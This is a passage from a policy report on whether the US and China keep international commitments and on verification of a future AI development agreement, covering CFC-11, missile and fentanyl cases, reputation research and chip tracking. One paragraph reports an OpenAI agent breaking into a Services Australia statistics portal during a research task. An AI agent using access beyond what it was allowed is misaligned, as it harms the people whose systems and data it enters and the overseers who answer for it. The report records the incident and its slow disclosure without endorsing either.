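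China at first denied the claims, and at a meeting of the protocol's members in July 2018 its delegation condemned the group's "baseless accusations", though it praised the scientists' work. By November it admitted that its monitoring system was "extremely weak". In a national campaign between August and October, inspectors had checked 1,172 companies, found CFC-11 in products from ten of them, and uncovered two production sites with 29.9 tonnes of the chemical. China ran a second national campaign in the summer of 2019.

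These seizures were tiny. According to Hou (2019), in *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances*, a report in the state newspaper China Daily, the authorities had seized another 84 tonnes between 2010 and mid-2018. Both amounts together are less than 2% of the extra 7,000 tonnes or so that eastern China was emitting each year:

(84 + 29.9) ÷ 7,000 ≈ 1.6%

Either inspectors missed most of the trade or most of its operators had shut down before inspectors came. There is some evidence that they shut down early. NOAA dates the fall in production to 2017–2018, so part of it may have happened before the first campaign. China's enforcement probably contributed to the lower emissions in 2019, but the timing makes it hard to say how much.

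Nothing published shows that Beijing ordered or wanted the production. Some evidence suggests that local officials tolerated it. According to the trade publication Cooling Post, one company representative told undercover investigators that local officials phoned him before inspections and told him to shut the factory. He thought the investigators were customers, and nobody has confirmed his story. The state's limited ability to police the industry explains more of the case, because most of the firms are small and China's regulators had little independent monitoring.

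China probably fell short of its obligations, whatever Beijing knew. The protocol holds each member to a result, because it must "ensure" that its production stays within the limit. By then, that limit was zero apart from narrow exemptions. CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado, described the episode as the first known substantive violation of the protocol. The other members do not appear to have formally declared China in breach. They asked for more research and told everyone to keep CFC-11 phased out.

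### Why outside measurement mattered

China could not have corrected its official figures using its own inspections, which had found only 14 cases involving CFC-11 in more than eight years. According to Hou, the industry's association calculated as late as May 2019 that significant use of the chemical in China was "impossible". China could dismiss an undercover investigation as unreliable, but air measurements from instruments in other countries were harder to dismiss because anybody with the right expertise could check them.

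The same stations later confirmed that emissions had fallen, so other governments did not have to take China's word for that either. But the method was slow. Emissions began to rise in about 2013, and the first study appeared in 2018. A five-year delay was tolerable for the ozone layer, whose recovery is not expected to be set back substantially, but it would be far too long for an agreement on AI. The networks have since detected unexpected emissions of other controlled chemicals, and Yang writes that China is again under suspicion.

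### Missile parts

China's record on missile exports is harder to excuse. In a political commitment in November 2000, its foreign ministry said that China had "no intention" of helping any country develop ballistic missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It also promised better export controls, which China published in August 2002. In return, the United States waived some sanctions over earlier Chinese exports.

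The US State Department later found that China had failed to keep it. Rosa Hernández and Quinn report that the United States sanctioned three Chinese entities in 2021 for supplying Iran, North Korea or Syria. The department's compliance reports for 2024 and 2025 no longer mention the issue, but its other reports do. According to the Washington Times (2026), the Congressional Research Service concluded in a May 2026 study that China's government no longer transferred complete missile systems or took a direct part in nuclear proliferation, but that Chinese companies kept selling equipment and technology. Most of the evidence comes from the US government.

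If that is accurate, the state kept part of its promise and did too little about the rest. It is much less plausible that China couldn't act against a supplier the United States had identified. The US Treasury sanctioned the company of one alleged supplier to Iran, Li Fangwei, in 2006. When American prosecutors unsealed charges against him in 2014, they alleged that he was still running the business. China says American sanctions on its companies illegally extend US law, but that doesn't explain why its own export controls failed for so long.

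Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, said that China had never put enough effort into stopping the trade, and that after 20 years "it becomes a choice". That is a fair test of whether China tolerated the trade, but it does not show that China directed it, and under Article 8 the exports would still not count as China's own acts.

### Fentanyl chemicals

China kept one promise about fentanyl, the synthetic opioid behind most American overdose deaths. Xi told Trump in December 2018 that China would control all fentanyl-type drugs, and it did so from May 2019. Direct shipments of the finished drug to the United States fell sharply, and Chinese sellers turned to precursors, the chemicals Mexican gangs use to make fentanyl.

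China may be partly unable to stop these sales. Many precursors have lawful uses, and when a government restricts one, chemists can often switch to another. Selling a chemical that no treaty lists also may not break any international rule. China says that it has some of the world's strictest drug laws and that American demand is the root of the problem.

Other evidence suggests that China chose to limit its enforcement. In August 2022 it suspended cooperation with the United States on drug control because Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. After the United States agreed at Busan to halve its fentanyl tariff, China quickly began requiring licences to export 13 precursor chemicals to North America. China had evidently been able to do more and was waiting for something in return.

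In April 2024, a congressional committee made the stronger charge that China had subsidised the trade through tax rebates on exports of fentanyl-type drugs and their precursors. If true, that was a serious failure of control, but rebates on a long list of chemicals are weak evidence that the government wanted to supply drug gangs. Mexico has a similar complaint about the United States, whose gun shops supply many of the weapons Mexican gangs use, but few people would conclude that the US government is arming the gangs.

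### When Texas said no

The best American example involves a state government instead of a company. In March 2004, in the Avena case, the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had failed to tell 51 Mexicans facing the death penalty about their right to contact their consulate, and that American courts had to review their convictions and sentences.

President George W. Bush wanted to comply, and in February 2005 he instructed state courts to carry out the reviews, but Texas refused. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court sided with Texas by six votes to three. It accepted that the International Court of Justice's ruling bound the United States under international law, but held that the ruling was not automatically enforceable in American courts and that the president could not make it enforceable by himself. Congress could have done that by passing a law.

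Texas executed José Medellín on 5 August 2008, three weeks after the International Court of Justice had ordered the United States to prevent it. The court later found that the United States had violated the order, even though Texas had carried out the execution and Washington had objected. Under international law, a state of a federation is part of the country, and a country may not use its domestic law as an excuse.

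Bush could not comply on his own, but Congress could have made the United States comply. Members introduced bills to provide the missing reviews, but none became law, while Texas executed at least four more of the Mexicans covered by the ruling. Van Diepen's test therefore counts against Washington too. The American violation was completely open, though, whereas Chinese companies hid their production of CFC-11.

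### Who would watch the AI companies?

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would ban the most dangerous AI development for 20 years. Independent national regulators would license large training runs and shut down forbidden ones. A critic who tested the plan for weaknesses doubts that a regulator in China could be independent, because officials and well-connected companies would pressure it.

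Local governments are another weak point. Chinese officials earn promotion partly through growth and investment, so those in a province with a successful AI company have a reason to warn it about inspections. The critic cites a clean-air campaign that began in 2013, during which local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported pollution and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspectors. Scientists traced most of eastern China's extra CFC-11 to the same two provinces.

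A company could also deceive an honest regulator. It might train several models that each stay below the limit, partly on smuggled chips, and then combine them into a more capable system. The critic suggests that Communist Party committees inside technology companies could help with enforcement. That might work, but it would also make it harder for Beijing to claim afterwards that it hadn't known about a violation.

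American companies do not always report incidents to governments promptly either. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI told the agency on 10 September, in an email to a public inbox for security tips. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

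The warning arrived 83 days after the breach and 29 days after OpenAI documented it. The Australian government took another nine days to tell the prime minister's office. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts first and should have informed those affected much sooner. He also agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach on its own, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

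The US government did not direct any of this, and OpenAI eventually came forward voluntarily. The delay still matters for an AI agreement, because a training run releases nothing that a station in a neighbouring country could measure. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't tell whether its chips are training a forbidden model, so regulators would depend heavily on what companies told them. A company would know about its own large training run from the start, which makes the 29 days the more relevant figure. Even 29 days is about a sixth of the six-month American lead that Scher and colleagues estimate.

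Congress could avoid another *Medellín* by regulating AI companies directly. It would need federal inspectors or states willing to do the inspections, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that the federal government may not compel state officials to run its programmes.

Whether a company's hidden training run put its government in breach would depend on the wording of the agreement. If each government had promised to ensure that nobody on its territory exceeded the cap, the United States would be in breach as soon as an American company did so, even if the company had lied to American officials. If each had promised only to be diligent in preventing violations, China would have to show that American officials should have known about the run and failed to act.

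## Does a state's record predict its conduct in other fields?

A state's past conduct on missiles, soybeans and coal plants is a guide to its conduct on AI only if states behave in much the same way across fields. Scholars have argued for decades about whether they do. Most of this work studies reputation, which is what others infer from a state's record, and less of it tests whether those inferences turn out to be right. If Chinese officials distrust an American promise on AI because the United States left the Iran nuclear deal, an agreement becomes harder to reach, even if that exit is a poor guide to what the United States would do about AI.

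### One reputation or several?

In *How International Law Works* (2008), the law professor Andrew Guzman argued that reputation gives states a reason to keep their promises. A state that keeps its promises can get more in return for its next one, so breaking a promise hurts the state even when nobody punishes it. Guzman allows that a state's reputation may differ between fields, but expects some of it to carry over. Michael Tomz tested a related idea on three centuries of lending to governments in *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007). Investors charged unfamiliar borrowers higher interest rates, lowered the rates as they repaid, and thought especially well of governments that paid in hard times. Tomz's evidence all comes from lending, so it shows that reputation can matter, but not how much a state's reputation in one field affects its reputation in others.

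Brewster points out that Guzman's book uses "reputation" to mean a reputation for obeying international law, not for being a good global citizen. A state can keep every treaty it joins and still annoy other governments by staying out of the International Criminal Court or the Kyoto Protocol. Much of the criticism of the United States concerns its reputation as a global citizen. Brewster adds that if states' past actions do little to predict their future ones, reputation will do much less to make them comply.

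The main alternative view, which Downs and Jones (2002) set out in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, is that nearly every state has several reputations. A state often keeps some agreements much better than others, and its partners would be foolish to ignore this. When Downs and Jones wrote, the United States had paid its NATO bills but was behind on its United Nations dues, and officials at each organisation planned around its record with that organisation. The United States and its European allies also fought Slobodan Milošević's Yugoslavia together during a trade dispute over bananas.

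Downs and Jones explain these differences by changes in the burden of compliance. A recession or a war can make a promise harder to keep, and a state defects when the burden outweighs the agreement's value to it. A breach should therefore reduce trust in another agreement only if similar shocks affect the burden of both and the state values the other agreement no more than the one it broke.

Under the first condition, the cause of a breach matters more than its subject. The United States defended its steel tariffs, and China its Hong Kong security law, by claiming that only the state itself can judge its security. Either might make the same claim about a training run, so these two cases may be better evidence about an AI agreement than a shortfall in farm purchases. The second condition is harder to apply, because nobody knows how highly the two governments would value an AI agreement. If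 both believed that it protected them from a catastrophe, they would have a strong reason to keep it, even if they had broken agreements in other fields.

Downs and Jones expect defections from trade and security agreements to have the widest implications, because recessions and security crises affect many other commitments. They concede that little is known about how closely the burdens of different agreements rise and fall together.

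States sometimes retaliate in one field for conduct in another, but Downs and Jones argue that this doesn't show they judge each other by a single reputation. The United States periodically threatened to oppose China's entry into the WTO to force a change in its human rights policy. It didn't also threaten to shut China out of environmental or arms agreements, as it might have if it had thought China unreliable everywhere. China's suspension of drug cooperation after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan also looks like an attempt to change the other side's policy.

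A good record can mislead too. Downs and Jones describe a model by the economist Joel Sobel in which a player builds a good reputation while little is at stake and exploits it later, when there is more to gain by cheating. A state that has kept a dozen easy promises may not yet have had a chance to gain more by breaking one than it would lose in reputation.

### The case against reputation

Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press doubt that a state's past conduct matters much, at least in military crises. Both write about resolve (a state's willingness to risk war for its aims), not treaty compliance.

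In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Mercer drew on psychological research showing that people tend to attribute conduct they dislike to character and conduct they welcome to circumstances. So when an adversary backs down, leaders attribute this to the situation and do not expect it to back down next time, but an adversary that stands firm can gain a reputation for firmness. If the same habit applies to treaties, each government will treat the other's breaches as proof of its nature and its compliance as a matter of convenience. Dodge and Hochberg's essay and the Chinese government's papers on American conduct both seem to show a little of this habit.

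Press's *Calculating Credibility* (2005) examined European politics in the 1930s and American dealings with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. He found that Nazi leaders and American policymakers predicted what an opponent would do from its military power and its interests in the dispute. He found no evidence that they relied on its record of backing down. Ted Hopf had similarly found that Soviet leaders did not use American conduct in peripheral regions to predict what the United States would do in Europe or East Asia.

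Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) argue in *Revisiting Reputation* that these studies looked for reputation in the wrong place. Leaders judge an opponent's interests partly by its past actions, and then have no reason to mention those actions. In a crisis they also focus on new information, such as troop movements. Past conduct should therefore matter most before a crisis, when a government is deciding whether to start a dispute.

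Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister had concluded from British conduct since the Suez crisis of 1956, most recently in Rhodesia, that Britain would not fight over a colonial possession. A historian who studied only the weeks after the invasion would find no direct sign of this reasoning. The inference from Britain's record was influential but wrong, since Britain did fight. Critics of the US or Chinese government who predict its conduct on AI from its past could make a similar mistake.

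Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo then tested their argument on 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001. They counted a state as having a bad reputation if it had yielded in a dispute without using force, and treated the effect as fading to nothing over ten years. They controlled for military strength, alliances, geography and how often the state got into disputes.

| State's recent conduct | Later challenges |
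|---|---|
| Yielded the year before | More than twice as likely as for a state that had not yielded in ten years |
| Yielded the year before, leaving out the country it yielded to | About 60% more likely |
| Yielded over territory the year before | A new territorial challenge was more than 15 times as likely |
| Yielded over something else | A much smaller rise in territorial challenges, not statistically significant |
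| No military victory in ten years | 50% more likely than for a state that had won by force the year before |

After a state had backed down, a change of leader made no clear difference to how likely it was to face a challenge.

These results contradict the strongest version of the sceptics' claim, but they are less helpful for arguing from trade to AI, because the effect was large within one type of dispute and weak across types. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also leave open whether reputations for honesty and reliability spread as widely as a reputation for resolve. The study measures how challengers behaved and does not show that states which had yielded once yielded again.

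A sceptic writing in the online magazine War on the Rocks accepted that a state's record probably influences its adversaries, but rejected the idea that the United States must intervene in one country to make its threats against another work.

### Allies, lenders and survey respondents

Research on alliances is more relevant because it deals with promises. States that uphold their alliances are more sought after as allies and get better terms than states that break their word, according to a research summary in *War on the Rocks*. Douglas Gibler's *The Costs of Reneging* (2008) found that leaders' records of honouring alliances affected whether they could form new ones.

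In *Reputation, Symmetry, and Alliance Design* (2012), Michaela Mattes found that partners of similar strength were more likely to add burdensome provisions to make a new alliance reliable if one of them had violated an earlier alliance. They did not simply refuse to deal with each other. The United States and China could respond to their suspicions in the same way, by agreeing to more inspection.

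All these studies compare alliances with alliances. The evidence on debt also covers only one field, but it includes what states did as well as what others expected. In *Debt Intolerance* (2003), Carmen Reinhart, Kenneth Rogoff and Miguel Savastano showed that countries that have defaulted tend to default again, often at levels of debt that other countries manage easily. They blamed weak institutions, which can last for generations. A breach with a lasting cause is a better predictor of later conduct than one caused by a passing shock.

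Survey experiments can vary a state's record while keeping everything else the same. Joshua Kertzer, Jonathan Renshon and Keren Yarhi-Milo asked Americans to compare pairs of invented countries in a dispute and say which was more likely to stand firm (*How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, 2021). Respondents considered past actions together with military capabilities and what each country had at stake, although scholars have treated past actions as a rival explanation to the other two. In *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (2018), Renshon, Allan Dafoe and Paul Huth ran two experiments, one about a conflict between the United States and Iran. They found large reputation effects for countries and moderate ones for leaders. A leader's own record mattered more when the leader had more influence over the decision.

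Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* that a leader's choices at home can shape expectations abroad, perhaps as much as past foreign policy does. If so, Chinese officials might learn something about a president's firmness from a fight with Congress. But these experiments and arguments concern crises, and a leader who is firm in a crisis might be more willing than others to break an inconvenient treaty.

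### What leaving a treaty does elsewhere

Schmidt's study of treaty exits is the best direct evidence on whether damage spreads between fields. The 7.9% fall in ratifications by the other members is small in absolute terms. Schmidt gives the example of an average treaty, with about 25 members, each joining the departing state in about 2.1 agreements a year:

25 × 2.1 × 7 ≈ 368 ratifications expected over seven years

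368 × 0.079 ≈ 29 ratifications lost

He then divided the treaties into two groups, with economic and security treaties in one and environmental and human rights treaties in the other. A state that leaves a treaty in the first group directly harms the other members, while the harm from leaving one in the second is smaller or more widely spread. Leaving a treaty in either group reduced later cooperation within that group. Only exits from economic and security treaties clearly reduced cooperation in the other group as well.

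This fits Downs and Jones's expectation that trade and security matter most, although Schmidt explains it differently. He thinks members react because they experienced the broken commitment themselves and have to live with its consequences. Exits are public, so if they showed that a state was generally unreliable, states outside the treaty should have reacted too, and they did not. The evidence for spillover has weaknesses, since only nine of the exits were from security treaties and the spillover shrank when he removed treaties that belonged to both groups.

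Partners and outsiders reacted differently when France withdrew in 1966 from NATO's agreement on the status of forces. When President Charles de Gaulle said American troops must leave, Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked whether that included the dead Americans in military cemeteries. NATO members joined fewer agreements with France for several years, but their cooperation had recovered by 1972. The Soviet ambassador, by contrast, said his country would be happy to sign an alliance or non-aggression treaty with France, which suggests that a rival that gains from a state's exit may not hold it against that state.

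In Schmidt's data, the states that left an agreement joined fewer treaties afterward, both with its members and with non-members. This hints that governments which leave one agreement may be turning away from agreements in general, but it does not show that they break more of them. Schmidt is clear that this change does not explain why the other members pulled back.

In the doctoral dissertation *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, Bang-Jensen distinguishes two patterns of treaty withdrawal and argues that a state's tendency towards either depends partly on features of the state, such as political trust, and partly on how legalised the treaty is. If that is right, the number of treaties a state has left reflects the kinds of treaties involved as well as the state itself.

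Recent American withdrawals from international agreements seem to have left global public support for such agreements largely intact, according to Arias in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* Withdrawal announcements are most likely to weaken Republicans' support for specific forms of cooperation, which could make the next exit in the same field a little easier domestically.

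### Why a good record may flatter a state

States mostly join treaties they expect to keep. A high compliance rate may therefore show that a government chose its treaties carefully, and be weak evidence of how it would behave under a demanding one. Researchers call this a selection problem.

Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can accept Article VIII of its founding treaty, which bars them from restricting payments for trade and other current transactions. Beth Simmons (2000) studied up to 133 members between 1967 and 1997. Countries that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations, compared with 76% for countries that had not. After accounting for economic conditions and other measurable differences, Simmons found that accepting the article made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions.

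Von Stein (2005) objects in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* that the countries that signed were different from the start. She compares the problem to testing a drug by letting sick and healthy people choose whether to take it. The IMF first presses countries to lift their restrictions and then encourages those that have done so to sign. In the four years or so before signing, future signatories already behaved much like countries that had signed, and the share of them with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%.

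Von Stein used a statistical model to account for differences nobody can measure directly, such as a government's commitment to open markets. This reduced the estimated effect to about 13 points, and she concluded that the legal promise had little effect of its own.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both attract governments that already intend to comply and keep them complying when that becomes harder. A government may also lift restrictions early because it is about to promise not to use them. Simmons and Hopkins attributed most of the gap between 27 and 13 points to technical choices, particularly how von Stein's model handled the passage of time, and thought selection explained little of it.

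They then matched countries that signed with similar countries that had not. They found close matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories, depending on how they filled gaps in the data, and left out the rest. In the year after signing, the matched signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to have restrictions, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 43 points. That range is wide, and matching cannot rule out differences that nobody measured. The treaty probably did constrain governments, but how much is still uncertain.

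The same problem affects any comparison of the United States and China. China has a good record on its wind and solar power commitments, but these suited its industry. The United States stays out of many treaties whose obligations it might have broken. Neither record includes the commitments that the government refused to make, and an AI agreement would require more than most of the commitments that either government accepted.

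Selection could also help an AI agreement. If signing would hurt a government that planned to break the agreement, a signature would be evidence that the signing government intended to comply, at least while it remained in power. But a government that plans to cheat will gladly sign if it doesn't expect to be caught. The IMF could see payment restrictions, whereas inspectors might not see a hidden training run, so the quality of verification would determine how much a signature reveals.

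### An invented calculation

Bayes' rule shows how much one exit should change a partner's opinion. All the figures here are invented. State C thinks there is a 0.7 probability that State A is reliable. A reliable state leaves an agreement with probability 0.2, and an unreliable one with probability 0.6. State A then leaves a trade treaty:

0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, the probability that A is reliable and leaves

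0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, the probability that A is unreliable and leaves

0.14 ÷ (0.14 + 0.18) ≈ 0.44, the probability that A is reliable, given that it left

This is the estimate for trade. Suppose there is only an even chance that the trait carries over to AI. If it does, C should use 0.44. If it doesn't, C has learned nothing and should stay at 0.7:

0.5 × 0.44 + 0.5 × 0.7 ≈ 0.57

The answer would be 0.46 with a 0.9 chance of carrying over and 0.67 with a 0.1 chance. Guzman would presumably choose a higher chance than Downs and Jones, who would want to know why A left. The other assumptions also affect the answer, and the table changes them one at a time while keeping the chance of carrying over at 0.5.

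| Assumption changed | Reliability in trade | Reliability on AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| C starts at 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| C starts at 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Reliable states leave with probability 0.4 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Reliable states leave with probability 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| A leaves two treaties for unrelated reasons | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| A leaves one treaty and keeps two others | 0.76 | 0.73 |

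In the last row, C trusts A slightly more at the end than at the start, so a list of exits that omits the treaties a state kept can suggest that trust should fall when it should rise. The kept treaties raise C's estimate this much only because unreliable states leave such treaties 60% of the time. If a treaty is so easy that reliable states keep it with probability 0.95 and unreliable ones with probability 0.9, the selection problem arises again, and keeping the treaty raises C's estimate only from 0.70 to 0.71.

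The row with two exits assumes that the exits had unrelated causes. Donald Trump took the United States out of the INF Treaty, the Iran deal, the Open Skies Treaty and the Paris Agreement. Those exits had some separate causes, but they also reflected his outlook, so treating them as four independent pieces of evidence would count that outlook four times.

C mostly wants to know whether A will leave the AI agreement. If the same exit probabilities apply there, the trade exit changes the forecast less than it changes C's opinion of A:

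Before: 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32

After: 0.57 × 0.2 + 0.43 × 0.6 ≈ 0.37

Now suppose that AI offers such a large advantage that even reliable states would leave with probability 0.5 and unreliable ones with probability 0.7. The forecast is 0.56 before A leaves the trade agreement and 0.59 after. The advantage from AI has raised the forecast by 24 percentage points, while A's record has raised it by only 3. Press's emphasis on current interests makes sense under these assumptions, even though A's character is real and C has judged it correctly.

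### Which old cases are relevant?

A past case is better evidence about an AI agreement when the state stood to gain a lot by breaking its promise. Few of the cases involve an advantage comparable to what a government might expect from leading in AI. Arms control comes closest, since the ABM and INF treaties limited weapons that American officials thought important to national security. A missed purchase target or a late licence for a payment card company shows how a government behaves when the stakes are modest.

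How much a state wanted what it agreed to give up also matters, because a state can easily keep a high-stakes treaty banning a weapon it never wanted. The ABM Treaty and China's coal pledge are more informative in this respect than the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit or China's solar targets.

How easily cheating can be detected affects both what a state does and what others know about it. Suppose a reliable state would cheat with probability 0.05 and an unreliable one with probability 0.4. If inspectors catch every violation, a clean record raises C's estimate of the probability that the state is reliable from 0.70 to 0.79. If they catch only a quarter of violations, the estimate rises only to 0.72. Good conduct under close observation is also a poor guide to conduct without it. China corrected most of the trade measures it lost cases over, which were public, but its factories kept using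 CFC-11 until foreign instruments detected it.

A state can also dispute what its record means. Morse and Pratt (2019) describe how accused governments first deny a violation or call it an accident, then play it down or recommit to the rules. On CFC-11, China moved from denial to a national enforcement campaign, and its partners had to decide whether the campaign showed a change of policy or an attempt to repair China's image.

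The evidence is mixed on whether a state's record remains informative after its leader changes. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that challengers kept judging a state by its past conduct under a new leader, and Schmidt found that the damage from leaving a treaty also outlasted the leader. But a state's policy can change abruptly with the person in charge, as American policy on the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement did. An old case is most informative if the same leader, or the same lasting institution, would make the decision on AI. Xi Jinping personally made the 2015 statements on the Spratlys and cyber theft, so while he remains in power they are better evidence of China's likely conduct than its 2001 promises on joining the WTO.

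## What does each record imply for an AI agreement?

A broken promise is most useful for predicting compliance with an AI limit if the state had a lot to gain by breaking its promise, could hide the violation, and could keep the gain for itself. Few cases in either country's record meet all three conditions.

### What Washington has reason to fear

| Chinese case | Possible gain | Hidden? | Who gained | How firm is the evidence? |
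|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge against commercial hacking | Substantial | Yes | Chinese companies | Fairly strong |
| Alleged nuclear test of 2020 | Possibly large | Yes | The armed forces | Inconclusive |
| CFC-11 production | Small | Yes | Small manufacturers | Strong, but not that Beijing wanted it |
| Military bases in the Spratlys | Large | No | The armed forces | Strong, though Xi's promise was loose |
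| Phase One purchases | Small | No | Chinese importers | Strong |

The hacking pledge is the closest match to an AI agreement for which there is good evidence, since China probably broke it in secret and Chinese companies stood to benefit. A nuclear test in 2020, if it happened, would be a closer match because the gain would have been military. American negotiators can see classified evidence about the test and may reasonably give it more weight than outsiders can.

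The CFC-11 case illustrates a different risk, that a Chinese company or province would hide a training run from Beijing. Washington therefore has good reason to fear a hidden project in China, whether run by the state or by a company. It has less reason to accept Dodge and Hochberg's claim that Beijing would sign an agreement in order to cheat. The nearest thing to evidence for their claim is the American assessment that China still had a biological weapons programme when it joined the ban in 1984, but the published version gives no proof.

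The record also gives little reason to fear that China would withdraw from an AI agreement. China has not withdrawn from any major arms control treaty it has joined, though those treaties have required it to give up little. It is more likely to stay in and reject a ruling, as it did over the South China Sea, or to change how it measures compliance, as it did with carbon intensity.

### What Beijing has reason to fear

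The ABM Treaty is the closest American parallel to an AI agreement, because the United States openly withdrew from it to build a technology that it limited. The Iran deal shows that a new president may also drop an agreement while the other side is complying. A Chinese planner should take seriously the possibility that the United States would openly withdraw from an AI agreement, particularly if American laboratories seem able to pull far ahead.

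The stakes of the steel tariffs are less comparable to those of an AI agreement, but the United States could defend a training run just as well with the security argument it made for the tariffs. Unratified treaties are a smaller danger to China. Its negotiators could waste years on one, but China could keep training models until the Senate voted.

Nothing in the record shows that the United States would sign a limit and secretly break it. The closest evidence is the germ bomblet and the other biodefence projects of 2001. China could not rely on American newspapers to reveal another such project. China may also blame the US government for what American companies do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) reports that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as an extension of American state power.

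Before the September talks, China's state broadcaster made a related complaint, saying that the United States must first prove, including through outside audits, that any rules bind its own companies. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that the United States has mostly met this condition, citing state investigations of OpenAI and an Illinois law that requires audits from 2028. This judgment is generous, because the federal scheme for restricting new models is secret and Beijing cannot check how strict it is.

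### Counting chips

The main remedy for secret cheating is to know where the chips are and how they are being used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings, because developers are learning to spread one training run across many sites. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to check that none were removed. The operator would log all the chips' work. Inspectors could then repeat a sample of that work in a data centre both governments trusted, and check that the chips had too few unexplained hours for a forbidden training run.

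This accounting matters because outsiders may not notice a small site. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on a single analysis for its evidence that outsiders can detect a facility as powerful as 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. It warns that nobody has established the smallest detectable size or studied deliberate concealment enough. Scher and colleagues' cap is 10²⁴ FLOP. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly 40% of its rated speed, a hidden site would reach the cap in:

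10,000 chips: 10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 250,000 seconds, or about 3 days

1,000 chips: about 29 days

128 chips: about 7 months

16 chips: about 5 years

Scher and colleagues would ban clusters of more than 16 such chips outside monitored facilities. They put the price of 16 at about $500,000 in 2025, so a thousand would cost around $31 million, which a government or a large company could easily afford. Inspectors who lost track of a thousand chips could miss a breach that took a month to carry out.

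Scher and Thiergart concede that most of their methods need years of development. One of the more practical methods restricts the connections between groups of perhaps 128 chips, so that each group can be used to answer users' questions but not as part of a large training run. By the arithmetic above, a single group could still pass the 10²⁴ cap in about seven months, so this method is better suited to a higher cap. Until better tools exist, Scher and Thiergart would rely on physical access to data centres, which requires more from the inspected state.

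### Who can order an inspection?

A challenge inspection lets one party demand to inspect a suspicious site. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives the host 24 hours to admit inspectors and allows up to 20 inspections a year in each country. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. This would probably stop anyone from removing thousands of chips, but operators could still end a run and delete its records.

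A serious weakness of the draft, however, is that the United States and China could each veto an inspection of itself, because they are the Executive Council's first members and inspections need the council's consensus. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors. Given China's response to the Iran snapback and American arguments about security, each government should expect the other to veto the inspections that matter most. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as their model, has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. In a council of two, the equivalent would be to let an inspection go ahead unless both members object.

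Catching a violation is useful only if the other state can still respond. Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, points out in *Proving the Negative* that inspectors who discover a forbidden training run after someone has copied the finished model are too late to give warning. Daley therefore wants chips to send reports during training, and penalties agreed in advance.

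### What inspectors learn along the way

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms agreements are rare because of a trade-off between transparency and security. A state has to reveal enough to show that it is complying, but the same access may expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war. If inspections would reveal too much, the state may prefer an arms race.

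Daley applies this to data centres, where the same chips may serve customers, scientists and spies. An inspector checking the size of a training run could also learn how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and how a leading laboratory organises its work. This risk grows as AI improves, because a rival can store records that look harmless and extract secrets from them later.

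He expects fear of espionage and doubt about compliance to increase each other. A government that fears espionage restricts what inspectors see, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand tougher inspections, which increase the fear of espionage. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

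Daley offers a partial remedy he calls filterability. Monitoring equipment would report only what inspectors need to judge compliance, and the inspected state could check what information had left the building. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) is more optimistic. It expects a project to build superintelligence to look quite different from ordinary commercial AI, so inspectors could examine it without seeing much else, especially if governments kept military computing in separate buildings. This is plausible for a few enormous data centres, but less so under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which commercial developers have already passed. A low cap gives more protection against an unexpected leap in AI, but inspectors would have to visit far more places with legitimate secrets.

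China has a particular reason to worry about a register of its chips, because an accurate one would help an attacker choose targets. In June 2025 American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites that international inspectors had been visiting. The draft by Scher and colleagues would itself allow members, as a last resort, to sabotage or strike facilities used for forbidden AI work.

### Making exit slower

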